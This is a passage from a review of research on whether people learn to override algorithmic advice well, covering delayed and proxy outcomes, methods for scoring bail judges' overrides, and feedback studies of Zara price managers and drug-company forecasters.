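Without outcomes, people could not tell the two advisers apart, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With outcomes, four questions were enough to make a large difference, because one adviser was always right and the other always wrong. In another of their experiments, which included an adviser that was right half the time, people with feedback accepted that adviser's final answer 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the adviser that had always been right and 61% for the one that had always been wrong. Either difference from 80% could be due to chance.

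## What happens to learning when outcomes arrive late?

In most of the experiments described so far, people who got feedback saw each outcome right after deciding. Courts, hospitals, banks and employers wait much longer, and the wait can depend on what the person decided. The figures below are rough and vary a lot from place to place:

| Setting | What comes early | What comes late |
|---|---|---|
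| Bail | A missed hearing, after weeks or a few months | A new arrest, at any time until the case ends, which can take a year or more |
| Cancer screening | A biopsy result, after days or weeks | A cancer in a patient sent home, often after one to three years |
| Lending | The first missed payments, after one to three months | Full repayment, after several years |
| Hiring | An early resignation, after a few weeks | A fair picture of performance, after six months to a year |

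A doctor who orders a biopsy against the algorithm's advice soon learns whether she was right. If she dismisses a patient the algorithm has flagged, she may not find out for years. At first, therefore, almost all of her overrides with known outcomes will be extra biopsies, even if she more often dismissed flagged patients.

Delay can also interfere with learning because people forget why they decided as they did. A judge might release a defendant in March against the algorithm's recommendation and hear in June that he missed his hearing. She can look up her decision, but the file may not show whether she released him because he had a steady job or because he seemed sincere. If she can't remember, she can't tell which of her reasons to trust less. Hindsight makes this worse because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. A short note written at the time of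 the decision would help with both problems.

When outcomes arrive late, people also make more decisions before they can learn from the first result. Rahmandad (2008) points out in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* that formal models of learning usually leave this out by assuming that results follow actions immediately. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, for example, the doctor learns each biopsy result before she sees her next patient.

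If nothing else changes, this wait only postpones learning, but people who override badly can add many more errors in the meantime. The judge in the earlier example makes 100 overrides a year. If only 30% of them are right, she adds about 19 errors before she could detect the problem from prompt outcomes, and about 59 if outcomes arrive a year late. If 45% are right, the same delay raises the total only from 78 to 88, because the problem takes years to detect anyway.

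The remaining difficulty is working out which decision caused a result. Psychologists have studied this mostly in simulations where each decision changes the situation the person faces next.

### Delays that people don't see

Berndt Brehmer had people play a fire chief who sends units to a simulated forest fire. Units take time to reach the fire and put it out. The experimenter can also add *dead time*, a wait before an order has any effect, or make the units report late. *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nählinder, 2004) summarizes the earlier results. People coped with the travel time by quickly sending a lot of units, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This may be because people can see a unit travel across the map but have to infer that a report is out of date.

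Even when people seemed to handle travel time well, they may not have learned much about the delay. Brehmer and Nählinder asked ten students to fight 28 fires each. A nearby fire needed one unit, but a distant one needed four because it would spread before help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They also moved units around before each fire started. In a second experiment, students who weren't allowed to do this didn't distinguish between the two kinds of fire. The students seem to have relied on the rule of thumb of responding fast with plenty of units.

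Late outcomes in lending or bail can lead people to overcorrect. Suppose a lender learns each month how the loans she made six months earlier are doing. In January she sees too many defaults and becomes stricter. The reports from February to June still cover loans she made before the change, so they look just as bad. If she overlooks this, she may become stricter every month, and by July she could be refusing many good borrowers without ever seeing that they would have repaid.

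The evidence that longer delays do more harm is somewhat mixed. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), Diehl had people try to keep a simulated stock at a target level while side effects of their own actions disturbed it. Their control got worse when the side effects were stronger, but he couldn't show that the length of the delay mattered. Later researchers generally count Diehl's 1995 study with John Sterman, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, among those that found delay harmful.

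Delay can also change which strategies people choose. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had people run a simulated service firm in which the full results of a strategy took time to appear. An earlier version of the work, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, reports that longer delays led people to favor strategies with quick returns, even when these were far from the best available. Random noise in the results hurt learning only when delays were short.

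Rahmandad and Gary also found that managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, and performed worse when the simulation didn't match those beliefs. None of this involved algorithmic advice, but it suggests that experienced professionals might be especially slow to give up a bad habit of overriding an algorithm if the evidence against that habit comes late.

Information about how the task works may help more than outcomes do. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback did best, followed by those who received guidance in advance. This fits the earlier findings on task information.

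### Which adviser was wrong?

A person with several AI advisers also has to work out whose advice caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft and up to seven one-minute turns. Each turn, they chose how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI recommended a number for defence and another a number for attack, and each had access only to its own region of the map. Players had 30 seconds for each decision. They could see a running score, but the final result came only at the end.

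Thirty video game players took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, who each played six games. The defence adviser's strategy was to send defenders immediately and together, but players generally scored best when they sent them late and a few at a time. Parakh and Feigh report that the timing of the attack mattered less. A player who lost after following both advisers should therefore have looked first at her defence.

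After a poor result, many players who had taken big risks changed strategy, as did many who had defended as the defence adviser recommended. Players who were already cautious mostly stayed cautious. Heavy defeats pushed people toward caution more than big wins did, but when Parakh and Feigh included milder results, the difference could have been due to chance. Many players also kept their defence as it was and delayed their attack in the next game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the attack adviser for losses that came mainly from the defence.

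This interpretation is plausible but weakly supported. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from players' moves alone and didn't analyse the trust ratings that players gave each adviser after every game. A player who delays her attack may just want to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming either adviser. The experiment also had no comparison group that learned the effect of each move immediately, so it can't show that delay caused the problem.

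Delaying the attack may have been a sensible response. The regression estimates and standard errors from one analysis seem to imply that players had attacked early in 16 of the 22 games that ended badly, but in only 8 of the 25 that ended well. Differences in how hard the games were could explain part of this gap, but it still makes it difficult to say that players changed the wrong thing.

### Using early signs of a late outcome

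An organization that can't wait for the real outcome can give people an early stand-in, which researchers call a *surrogate outcome*. In an invented example, an addiction clinic wants to know which patients will relapse within a year of leaving. It can tell within a week whether they missed their first follow-up appointment. Past records look like this:

| | Relapsed within a year | Did not relapse | All |
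|---|---|---|---|
| Missed first appointment | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Attended | 21 | 49 | 70 |

Missed appointments may be useful for predicting relapse, but they are much less useful for comparing decisions. Patients who missed the appointment were twice as likely to relapse (60% against 30%). Suppose that 50% of patients relapse if staff follow the algorithm's advice and 30% relapse if they override it. If patients who relapse and patients who don't each miss the appointment at the same rates as in the table, whichever decision staff make, then 33% and 28% of patients will miss it. Detecting this 5-point difference takes about 13 times as many patients as detecting the 20-point difference in relapses.

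If 100 patients would be enough to compare relapses, the clinic would need about 1,300 to compare appointments. At 100 patients a month, either comparison would take 13 months, since comparing relapses would mean one month of treating patients and 12 of waiting. The early sign saves time only if it is closely tied to the outcome or if the clinic has a lot of patients.

A decision can also affect the stand-in without affecting the outcome. If a counsellor gets credit for attendance, she may send taxis to bring patients to their first appointment. Attendance and her record would improve, but relapses might not fall. The clinic can catch this if it keeps recording relapses and checks whether attendance still predicts them.

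*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful way to use early signs. The work was on podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal was to suggest shows that people would keep listening to over the next 60 days. A *bandit algorithm* chooses among options and gets results only for the ones it chose, so it has to balance trying new options against using those that have done well. If it waited 60 days for each result, it would have almost no information about new shows.

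Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first uses complete listening histories for older shows to estimate how well each day's listening predicts the 60-day total. For a new show, it predicts the total from the days so far, and updates the prediction and its uncertainty as more days come in. It tries uncertain shows often enough to learn about them. Zhang and colleagues also measure how informative the early days are about the total, and prove a stronger performance guarantee when the early days are more informative. If the early days provide no information, the guarantee is the standard one for delayed results. In a large trial at Spotify, recommendations improved significantly when the algorithm used partial results.

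A lender could use the same idea in a feedback report. Suppose she made 50 loans against the algorithm's advice, and after six months 5 have defaulted and 45 borrowers are still paying. If the report counts the 45 as successes, her override accuracy appears to be 90%. But if past records show that 20% of borrowers who are still paying at six months default later, she should expect about 9 more defaults, which would lower her accuracy to 72%. Even 72% could be too high. The algorithm advised against lending to these borrowers, so they may be more likely to default later than the ordinary borrowers in the records.

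### When the recorded outcome is the wrong goal

Relapses eventually show whether missed appointments were a good stand-in. Some measures can never be checked this way because the outcome people care about is never recorded. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call these measures *proxy labels*. For example, courts use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and employers use managers' reviews as a proxy for job performance. Hospitals have used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, which led to racial disparities in access to care.

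Feedback based on a poor proxy can teach people to stop making good overrides. Suppose an algorithm chooses patients for an extra-care programme by predicting their costs. A nurse knows that a patient the algorithm left out is seriously ill but has trouble getting to a doctor, so she adds him. If the hospital judges her choice by his costs, which stay low because he still gets little treatment, it will tell her that she was wrong. After enough feedback like this, she may stop using information that the algorithm lacks.

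The opposite mistake is also possible. Guerdan and colleagues note that a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving his health. If joining raises costs for almost everyone, adding nearly any patient will look like a good override. In both cases the comparison also favours the algorithm, because its developers trained it to predict the proxy, while the nurse was trying to judge medical need.

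Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking a proxy against several other measures of the same goal. They also recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which people consider what would still worry them about a system that predicted the proxy perfectly. The nurse could say that even perfect predictions of cost would miss patients who can't get care.

Experiments have rarely dealt with these problems. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people making decisions with predictive algorithms. In 66 of them, researchers treated the recorded outcome as the real goal, the person had no extra information, and decisions didn't affect outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues found no experiment that separated justified doubts about an algorithm that predicts the wrong target from unjustified distrust of algorithms.

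### When the algorithm changes before the outcomes arrive

Delay harms learning most when an organization replaces its algorithm before the outcomes arrive. If outcomes take a year and a hospital installs a new version every nine months, a doctor will never see an outcome for the version she is using. Even if outcomes take three months and each version lasts a year, she sees results for at most three quarters of her overrides before the next version arrives. Developers of the leading general-purpose AI models now release new ones every few months, although a court or hospital may keep a specialized tool for years.

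An out-of-date record can be worse than no record. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate version of an AI can lead to worse decisions if it makes new mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one. In an invented example, a doctor has learned from experience to override the algorithm on scans that show an implant and follow it on the rest:

| Correct decisions | 100 scans with implants | 100 other scans | All 200 |
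|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Old algorithm alone | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| New algorithm alone | 95 | 65 | 160 |
| Doctor's habit with the old algorithm | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| Same habit with the new algorithm | 75 | 65 | 140 |
| Opposite habit with the new algorithm | 95 | 75 | 170 |

Her habit was right for the old algorithm, but she should do the opposite with the new one. If she doesn't know that the algorithm has changed, or knows only that the new version is more accurate overall, she has no reason to reverse her habit. The outcomes that arrive over the next year will seem to support it because they come from scans she read with the old version.

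The hospital can run the new algorithm on old scans whose outcomes it already knows, and compare the results with what the doctor thought at the time. This works best if she recorded her own view before seeing the old algorithm's advice. If the hospital kept only her final decisions, they would partly reflect the advice of a system it no longer uses.

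## How can overrides be scored when some outcomes are never seen?

Counting how many of a judge's overrides went well is a poor way to score them, because the outcomes of some are never seen. In an invented example, a judge overrides an algorithm 100 times. She releases 60 people it recommended detaining, and 42 of them come to court and stay out of trouble. She also detains 40 people it recommended releasing, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

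Her raw success rate, which leaves out her detentions, is 42 out of 60, or 70%. A colleague whose overrides were 90 detentions and 10 releases, 9 of which went well, would score 90%, although nobody could say whether most of his overrides were right.

We can at least work out the best and worst cases. If none of the 40 people in jail would have failed (by missing court or being arrested again), she was wrong to detain all of them, and her override accuracy is 42%. If all of them would have failed, it is 82%. These limits, called *bounds*, don't require guessing how the people she detained would have behaved. But they are too wide to show whether she was right more often than not.

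We could narrow them by looking at comparable people whom other judges released. Suppose 25% of those people failed. If the judge's 40 detainees would have failed at the same rate, she was right to detain 10 of them, and her override accuracy is 52%.

It is hard to decide who is comparable, because people with the same risk score can differ in ways that judges notice. Other judges may have released people with steady jobs, while she detained people who had threatened a witness. The 25% figure would then be too low. Her accuracy is 62% if half of her detainees would have failed, and below 50% if fewer than 20% would have. The comparison also assumes that other judges released people on similar terms, since people may behave better under supervision.

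### Learning from more lenient judges

Courts that assign cases almost at random offer a better comparison, because their judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose the judge and a lenient colleague each handle 200 people whom the algorithm recommends releasing:

| | The judge | Lenient colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 160 | 192 |
| Released and failed | 20 | 28 |
| Detained against advice | 40 | 8 |

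Between 28 and 36 of the colleague's 200 defendants would fail if released, where the upper figure counts all 8 people the colleague detained. The judge's 200 defendants should include about as many who would fail. The judge released 20 such people, so between 8 and 16 of the 40 people she detained would have failed. Her override accuracy is therefore between 50% and 58%.

This works even if the two judges disagree about who is risky. Many economic methods for comparing judges require *monotonicity*, which here means that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. Angelova and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming all judges are equally good at predicting who will fail, which is unsuitable for a study of differences in judges' skill.

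Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used lenient judges in another way. They compared New York City's bail judges with an algorithm, but knew the outcomes only for people whom judges had released. In one comparison, they started with the people released by the most lenient judges. The algorithm then chose the riskiest of them to detain, until it had detained as many people as a stricter judge would. The outcomes for everyone it left free were known because judges had released them too.

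In the example, the algorithm would detain 32 of the 192 people the colleague released. If fewer than 20 of the remaining 160 failed, the algorithm did better than the judge at the same release rate. But this comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judges detained.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could do substantially better than the judges. The judges had not seen its predictions, so the result is about their judgment rather than their overrides. In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as useful information.

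### Extending the line to full release

Even the lenient colleague detained 8 people whose outcomes we don't know. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) describes how a "supremely lenient" judge would solve this problem. She would release nearly everyone, so the failure rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants.

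A court may not have such a judge, but researchers can estimate the failure rate she would see by extrapolating from the judges it does have. The judge in the example released 80% of her defendants, and 12.5% of those failed. Her colleague released 96%, and 14.6% failed. A straight line through these two points reaches 15.1% at full release, or about 30 of her 200 defendants. The judge released 20 of those 30, so she was right about roughly 10 of the people she detained.

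| Method | Correct detentions, out of 40 | Override accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds alone | 0 to 40 | 42% to 82% |
| Comparison with the lenient colleague | 8 to 16 | 50% to 58% |
| Extending the line to full release | About 10 | 52% |

The line could bend at release rates higher than any judge's. The last few defendants, whom even lenient judges detain, could be far more dangerous than the rest. Here the colleague released 96% of her defendants, so even the worst case adds only 6 correct detentions. If the most lenient judge had released 85%, the result would depend much more on the shape of the line.

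Arnold and colleagues used the method to measure racial discrimination in New York City. To find out whether judges treated equally risky Black and white defendants differently, they needed the failure rate each group would have had if judges had released everyone.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used the same idea to study how judges override an algorithm. Their data covered 37,855 bail cases from the mid-Atlantic city, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The court ran day and night, with judges on rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended largely on when and where police made the arrest. Within the same shift and period, they found no sign that some judges got riskier defendants than others.

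They didn't calculate override accuracy as in the example above. If both kinds of error were equally bad, a detention would be justified only for someone more likely than not to fail. Only about 14% of the people recommended for release in this city would fail, so almost every detention against advice would count as a mistake. A judge who correctly identified the riskiest people but tolerated less risk than the algorithm's designers would score very poorly.

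They instead asked how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as the judge:

gap = failure rate among people the judge released − failure rate among people the algorithm would have released

If a judge is stricter than the algorithm but ranks people in the same order, her gap is zero. If it is positive, she is worse than the algorithm at telling who will fail. The researchers could observe the judge's failure rate directly, but had to estimate the algorithm's:

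1. They chose a risk-score cutoff and looked only at defendants at or below it, who are the people the algorithm would release at that cutoff.
2. For these defendants, they plotted each judge's release rate against her failure rate, and extended the line through the 62 judges to full release. This gave the algorithm's failure rate at that cutoff.
3. They repeated this for cutoffs that would release anywhere from just under 70% to 100% of all defendants.
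4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, and adjusted for luck when counting how many judges did worse.

For example, following the algorithm's recommendations would have released 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated failure rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and saw 17% fail would have a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

The average gap was 2.4 points, so judges could have had a failure rate about 15% lower while releasing just as many people. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 42% to 97%. From the bounds alone, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about people in jail.

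These details come from the 2023 working paper. The *Review of Economic Studies* later accepted the paper, and Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the journal version.

Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9% of those, or about 13 people, failed. The extended line implies that 14.7 of the 100 would fail if judges released everyone, which leaves only about 1.5 failures among the 17 people detained, or 9%. By this estimate, the detained defendants were safer on average than the released ones, which is surprising because judges were more likely to detain people with high risk scores.

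This calculation is rough, partly because Angelova and colleagues adjusted their estimate for differences between shifts. Its margin of error also allows a failure rate of up to about 21% among the people in jail, which would mean they were riskier than the people released. But the main finding doesn't depend heavily on the end of the line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

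Angelova and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that judges might have cared about something other than the average failure rate. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each failure by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse. At least 74% did worse in every group of defendants the researchers examined, including groups based on race, age and the seriousness of the charge.

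### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which suggests that letting people override it can improve decisions. To study what set these judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided all the judges into two groups. The better group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably includes some who did worse. Its average failure rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above. The overall average was 2.4 points above, which implies that the better group handled about a fifth of the cases.

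The better judges didn't override the algorithm significantly more or less often than the other judges, and the two groups had similar experience and political affiliations. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The two groups also used the algorithm's risk factors in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only those factors. The two models performed about equally well, slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed their model and the worse judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that private information helped the first group and hurt the second.

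Some of that information was in the reports the judges read. The worse judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number, although Angelova and colleagues say that lacking one predicts little. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people a pretrial officer had raised concerns about, although both were signs of higher risk.

However, some of the difference may come from the conditions judges set rather than from better prediction. The better judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the worse judges set cash bail more often. If treatment and supervision prevent failures, the better judges may have changed what defendants did, like the hiring manager who coached the people she hired. A colleague who learned to release the same people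 without ordering the same treatment and supervision might get worse results.

The two groups also reacted differently to news of a terrible outcome. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Usually, a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the worse judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. The extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and the failure rate among those still released didn't detectably improve. The worse judges therefore seem to have responded by overriding the algorithm more often, without becoming more accurate.

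In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay when deciding on cash bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. This is weak evidence because the sample is small. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the private characteristics of released defendants who failed. Judges would also need to know how many people with the same characteristics did not fail, or they could easily learn to detain people for traits that don't predict failure.

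### Randomizing whether the judge sees the advice

A court can avoid most of these assumptions by running an experiment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results from the Dane County trial. Court staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. The early data cover 1,891 people, each followed for a year:

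| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without cash bail | 705 | 705 |
| Of these, missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Of these, arrested for a new crime | 211 | 202 |

Because case numbers were effectively random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released without cash bail. If the advice had helped the judge identify them, fewer of the 705 people released when the judge had the advice would have missed court. The two figures are almost the same, so the advice made no visible difference overall. This conclusion doesn't depend on finding comparable defendants or on the shape of a line.

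The trial can't show which overrides were right, though. The totals would be the same whether the advice changed nothing or improved 50 decisions and worsened 50 others. The overrides also have no comparison group, because a judge who hasn't seen the advice can't override it.

Imai and colleagues tried to learn more by grouping people according to what they would do under each decision. Some would miss court whatever the judge decided, some would miss it only if released without cash bail, and others would always come. Nobody can tell which group someone belongs to, because each person gets only one decision. The researchers therefore had to assume that the judge's decisions were unrelated to any unrecorded facts that predict missing court.

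That assumption is doubtful, since the judge also read a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. Imai and colleagues therefore checked how much their results would change if the assumption were wrong. They concluded that the recommendations might be too harsh unless a new crime is considered very harmful.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. For example, a judge might find it safer to release someone if she can point to a recommendation. If she followed recommendations she disagreed with for this reason, her overrides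 would leave out those disagreements, so her override accuracy would not fully measure her private information.

### Testing whether college advisers know more than the data

In some jobs, people see every outcome but still don't know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers in an intensive programme at Georgia State University who used an algorithm to identify students at risk of dropping out. The university had randomly assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the programme group. But the trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgment.

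Schechtman and colleagues looked for that judgment in records of 5,269 meetings. The advisers noted which of 20 possible steps they took, such as telling a student to see an instructor or seek career counselling. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, and tested whether the advisers' steps were related to the students' later grades or to whether they stayed enrolled.

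Suppose two students have the same school grades, test scores and family finances. An adviser sends one of them to career counselling, and that student is more likely to stay at university. If this happens consistently, the adviser may know something that isn't in the data, such as which students are unsure why they are there.

Five kinds of step passed this test at the usual 5% level. If the researchers tested all 20 against both outcomes, about two of the 40 tests would pass by chance, so some of the five may be false alarms. The advisers' notes make the result more plausible, because they show advisers deciding what to do based on students' money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

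Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers "plausibly" targeted two out of three steps using information the algorithm lacked, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of their decisions were good. A step can pass the test because the adviser chose the right student, because it would have helped any student, or because the adviser recognized who would do well anyway and the step itself did nothing. They prove that no one can separate these explanations using data of this kind without an experiment.

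The study also doesn't measure overrides, because the researchers didn't have the risk predictions that the advisers saw. It tests whether advisers used information beyond the recorded data, which is necessary for good overrides but doesn't show that the advisers made any.

### What can these methods tell one judge?

The city's 62 judges handled about 610 cases each over three and a half years. At the overall override rate of 18%, each judge would have made about 110 overrides, too few for a precise score even if every outcome were known. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to tell how well each one performed.

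Still, the estimates partly reflect consistent differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used shrinkage to reduce the effect of luck on the earlier scores. Among 54 judges with enough cases, those whose earlier gap was 1 point higher had a later gap about 0.7 points higher on average. A court could reasonably use such scores to decide which judges to offer training first. It would pick some of the wrong people but do better than choosing at random.

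Arnold and colleagues found something similar for discrimination. In a simulation, they set release quotas for the judges who seemed to discriminate most. This reduced average discrimination by 36%, even though the estimates used to choose the judges were noisy.

The judge in the invented example would learn much less about herself. The estimate that she was right about 10 of her 40 detentions assumes that her 200 defendants included as many likely failures as everyone else's. Even with random assignment, the number of likely failures among her defendants could easily be 10 higher or lower by chance. She could therefore have been right about between 0 and 20 of the detentions, which puts her override accuracy between 42% and 62%. Adding thousands of her colleagues' cases wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from her own small caseload.

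She also can't learn from any of these methods which people she was right to detain. If she knew, she could go back to their files, find what they had in common and look for it in future cases. An estimate that 10 of the 40 would have failed can be a reason to detain fewer people against advice, but it can't help her choose whom to release.

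## Do professionals decide better after being shown their record?

Professionals who see a summary of their own record often change what they do, but usually only a little. Most of the measured change is in how often they follow a recommendation or guideline, which they do more after seeing their record. There is much less evidence that they learn which recommendations to override.

The most relevant evidence comes from managers who could change an algorithm's output when setting clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara or forecasting sales at a drug company. The larger trials gave bail judges and doctors feedback on their own decisions but did not test how they used an algorithm's advice.

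### Revenue figures for Zara's price managers

Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides each week how far to cut prices. From 2008, the company gradually gave these managers software that recommends the prices predicted to bring in the most revenue. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

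*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that many managers at Zara stores did not accept the prices that software recommended. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted the recommended price 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores, but only 46% of the time where another firm ran them as a franchise. They often cut a price that the software recommended leaving alone.

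The managers seem to have kept to an old rule of thumb: cut the price of anything that would otherwise still be in stock when the sale ended. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the algorithm's advice for each extra week the stock was likely to last. Selling everything doesn't always earn the most, though. A shop that sells 100 coats at €20 takes €2,000, but it would take €2,400 if it sold only 80 of them at €30.

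Zara changed the software's display twice to draw managers' attention to revenue. From summer 2011, managers saw their clearance revenue so far as a percentage of the stock's value at full price. If a manager's coats were worth €100,000 at full price and had brought in €45,000, she saw 45. From summer 2012, she also saw her own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year.

The first change had no detectable effect. After the second, franchise managers accepted 9.4 to 9.6 percentage points more of the recommendations than expected from the trend among managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the number meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

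But last year's figure doesn't show a manager whether the algorithm's recommended prices would have earned more. If she sees 45 this year and 50 last year, she knows only that she is behind. If the display made her follow the algorithm more, it probably did so by turning her attention from stock to revenue.

The evidence that the display caused the change is fairly good but not conclusive. Zara gave both changes to all managers at the same time, so no group went without them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the own-store managers as a comparison because those managers, unlike the franchise managers, had helped to develop the display. But the franchise managers started about 15 points behind and could have caught up for other reasons. The researchers accounted for some of those reasons by adjusting for the number of sales in which each country had used the software.

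Franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations changed the most. Acceptance rose by about 15 points in the lowest quarter of managers and fell by about 5 points in the highest. Zara would want this if the lowest quarter had been overriding too much. However, some of this pattern would appear without feedback, because people with unusually low or high acceptance rates in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

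The study measures how often managers accepted recommendations, but not how good their remaining overrides were. The pilot makes it likely that accepting more recommendations raised revenue on average. Revenue relative to the value of the stock improved between 2010 and 2013, but the collections and the economy also changed in those years. A franchise manager who knew about a local holiday might have had good reason to cut a price, and nobody checked whether managers kept making useful overrides like this one and stopped making bad ones.

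### Forecasters who adjusted almost everything

The drug company comes closer to measuring whether overrides improved. Its managers received a statistical forecast of next month's sales for each product in their country and could change it before submitting their own. Part of their bonus depended on accuracy. In an earlier study of the company's experts in 35 countries, Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, found that the experts' forecasts were at best as accurate as the model's, and more often worse. (An SKU is a single stocked product.)

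These managers already had outcome feedback, since they could see each month's actual sales. They still changed 99.7% of the model's forecasts in the year before the company gave them any further feedback.

In August and September 2007, the company brought the managers to its headquarters for a presentation. They saw how they had been adjusting the forecasts, which is cognitive feedback, and how accurate their own forecasts had been, which is a performance summary. They also learned more about how the model worked. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared the forecasts of 21 managers, each in a different country, in the 13 months before October 2007 and the three months from October on:

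| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 8,411 | 1,941 |
| Left the model's forecast unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Raised it | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Lowered it | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| Average size of change, as a share of the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Manager was less accurate than the model | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| Manager was more accurate than the model | 49.4% | 49.9% |

The managers changed their behaviour after the presentation, although they still adjusted more than 98% of the forecasts. Their adjustments became smaller on average, which seems to be mostly because they made fewer extreme ones. They more than doubled the model's forecast 2.6% of the time before the presentation and 1.6% afterwards. Increases of 25% to 100% were about as common as before.

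According to the table, managers' changes improved on the model's forecast 49.6% of the time before the presentation and 50.8% afterwards. These figures are rough, and the difference could easily be chance. The changes were about as likely to help as to hurt, both before and after the feedback.

The size of the errors matters as well as how often a manager beats the model. Before the presentation, the managers' forecasts missed by about 10 units more than the model's on average, and afterwards by about 70 units less. Sales varied so much that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance even on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, though Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy "improved substantially". Relative to each product's sales, the managers went from 1.8% worse than the model to 0.2% worse, which could well be chance.

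Thirteen of the 21 managers improved relative to the model on this measure. If feedback had no effect, at least 13 would improve about one time in five. The managers who reduced the size of their changes most also tended to gain the most accuracy. That fits the idea that they had been adjusting too much, but a manager who made a few very large changes in the first period would probably have made smaller changes and become more accurate even without feedback.

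The study has no comparison group, and the months after the presentation all fall at the end of the year, while the earlier period covers every season. The company also gave all the feedback at once, together with training on the model. Even if the managers improved, they may have learned more from the explanation of the model than from their own record, as laboratory evidence on task information suggests.

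Many forecasters never see a record like this. Legerstee and Franses cite two surveys in which 75% and 35.5% of respondents said they used feedback on forecast accuracy. The survey with the lower figure, by Gönül and colleagues, covered people who bought financial and economic forecasts. Those who received feedback on the accuracy of these forecasts adjusted them more. That could be sensible if the forecasts were poor, but people in the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments also became less willing to use a good algorithm after seeing its errors.

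### Bail judges who learned about their own decisions

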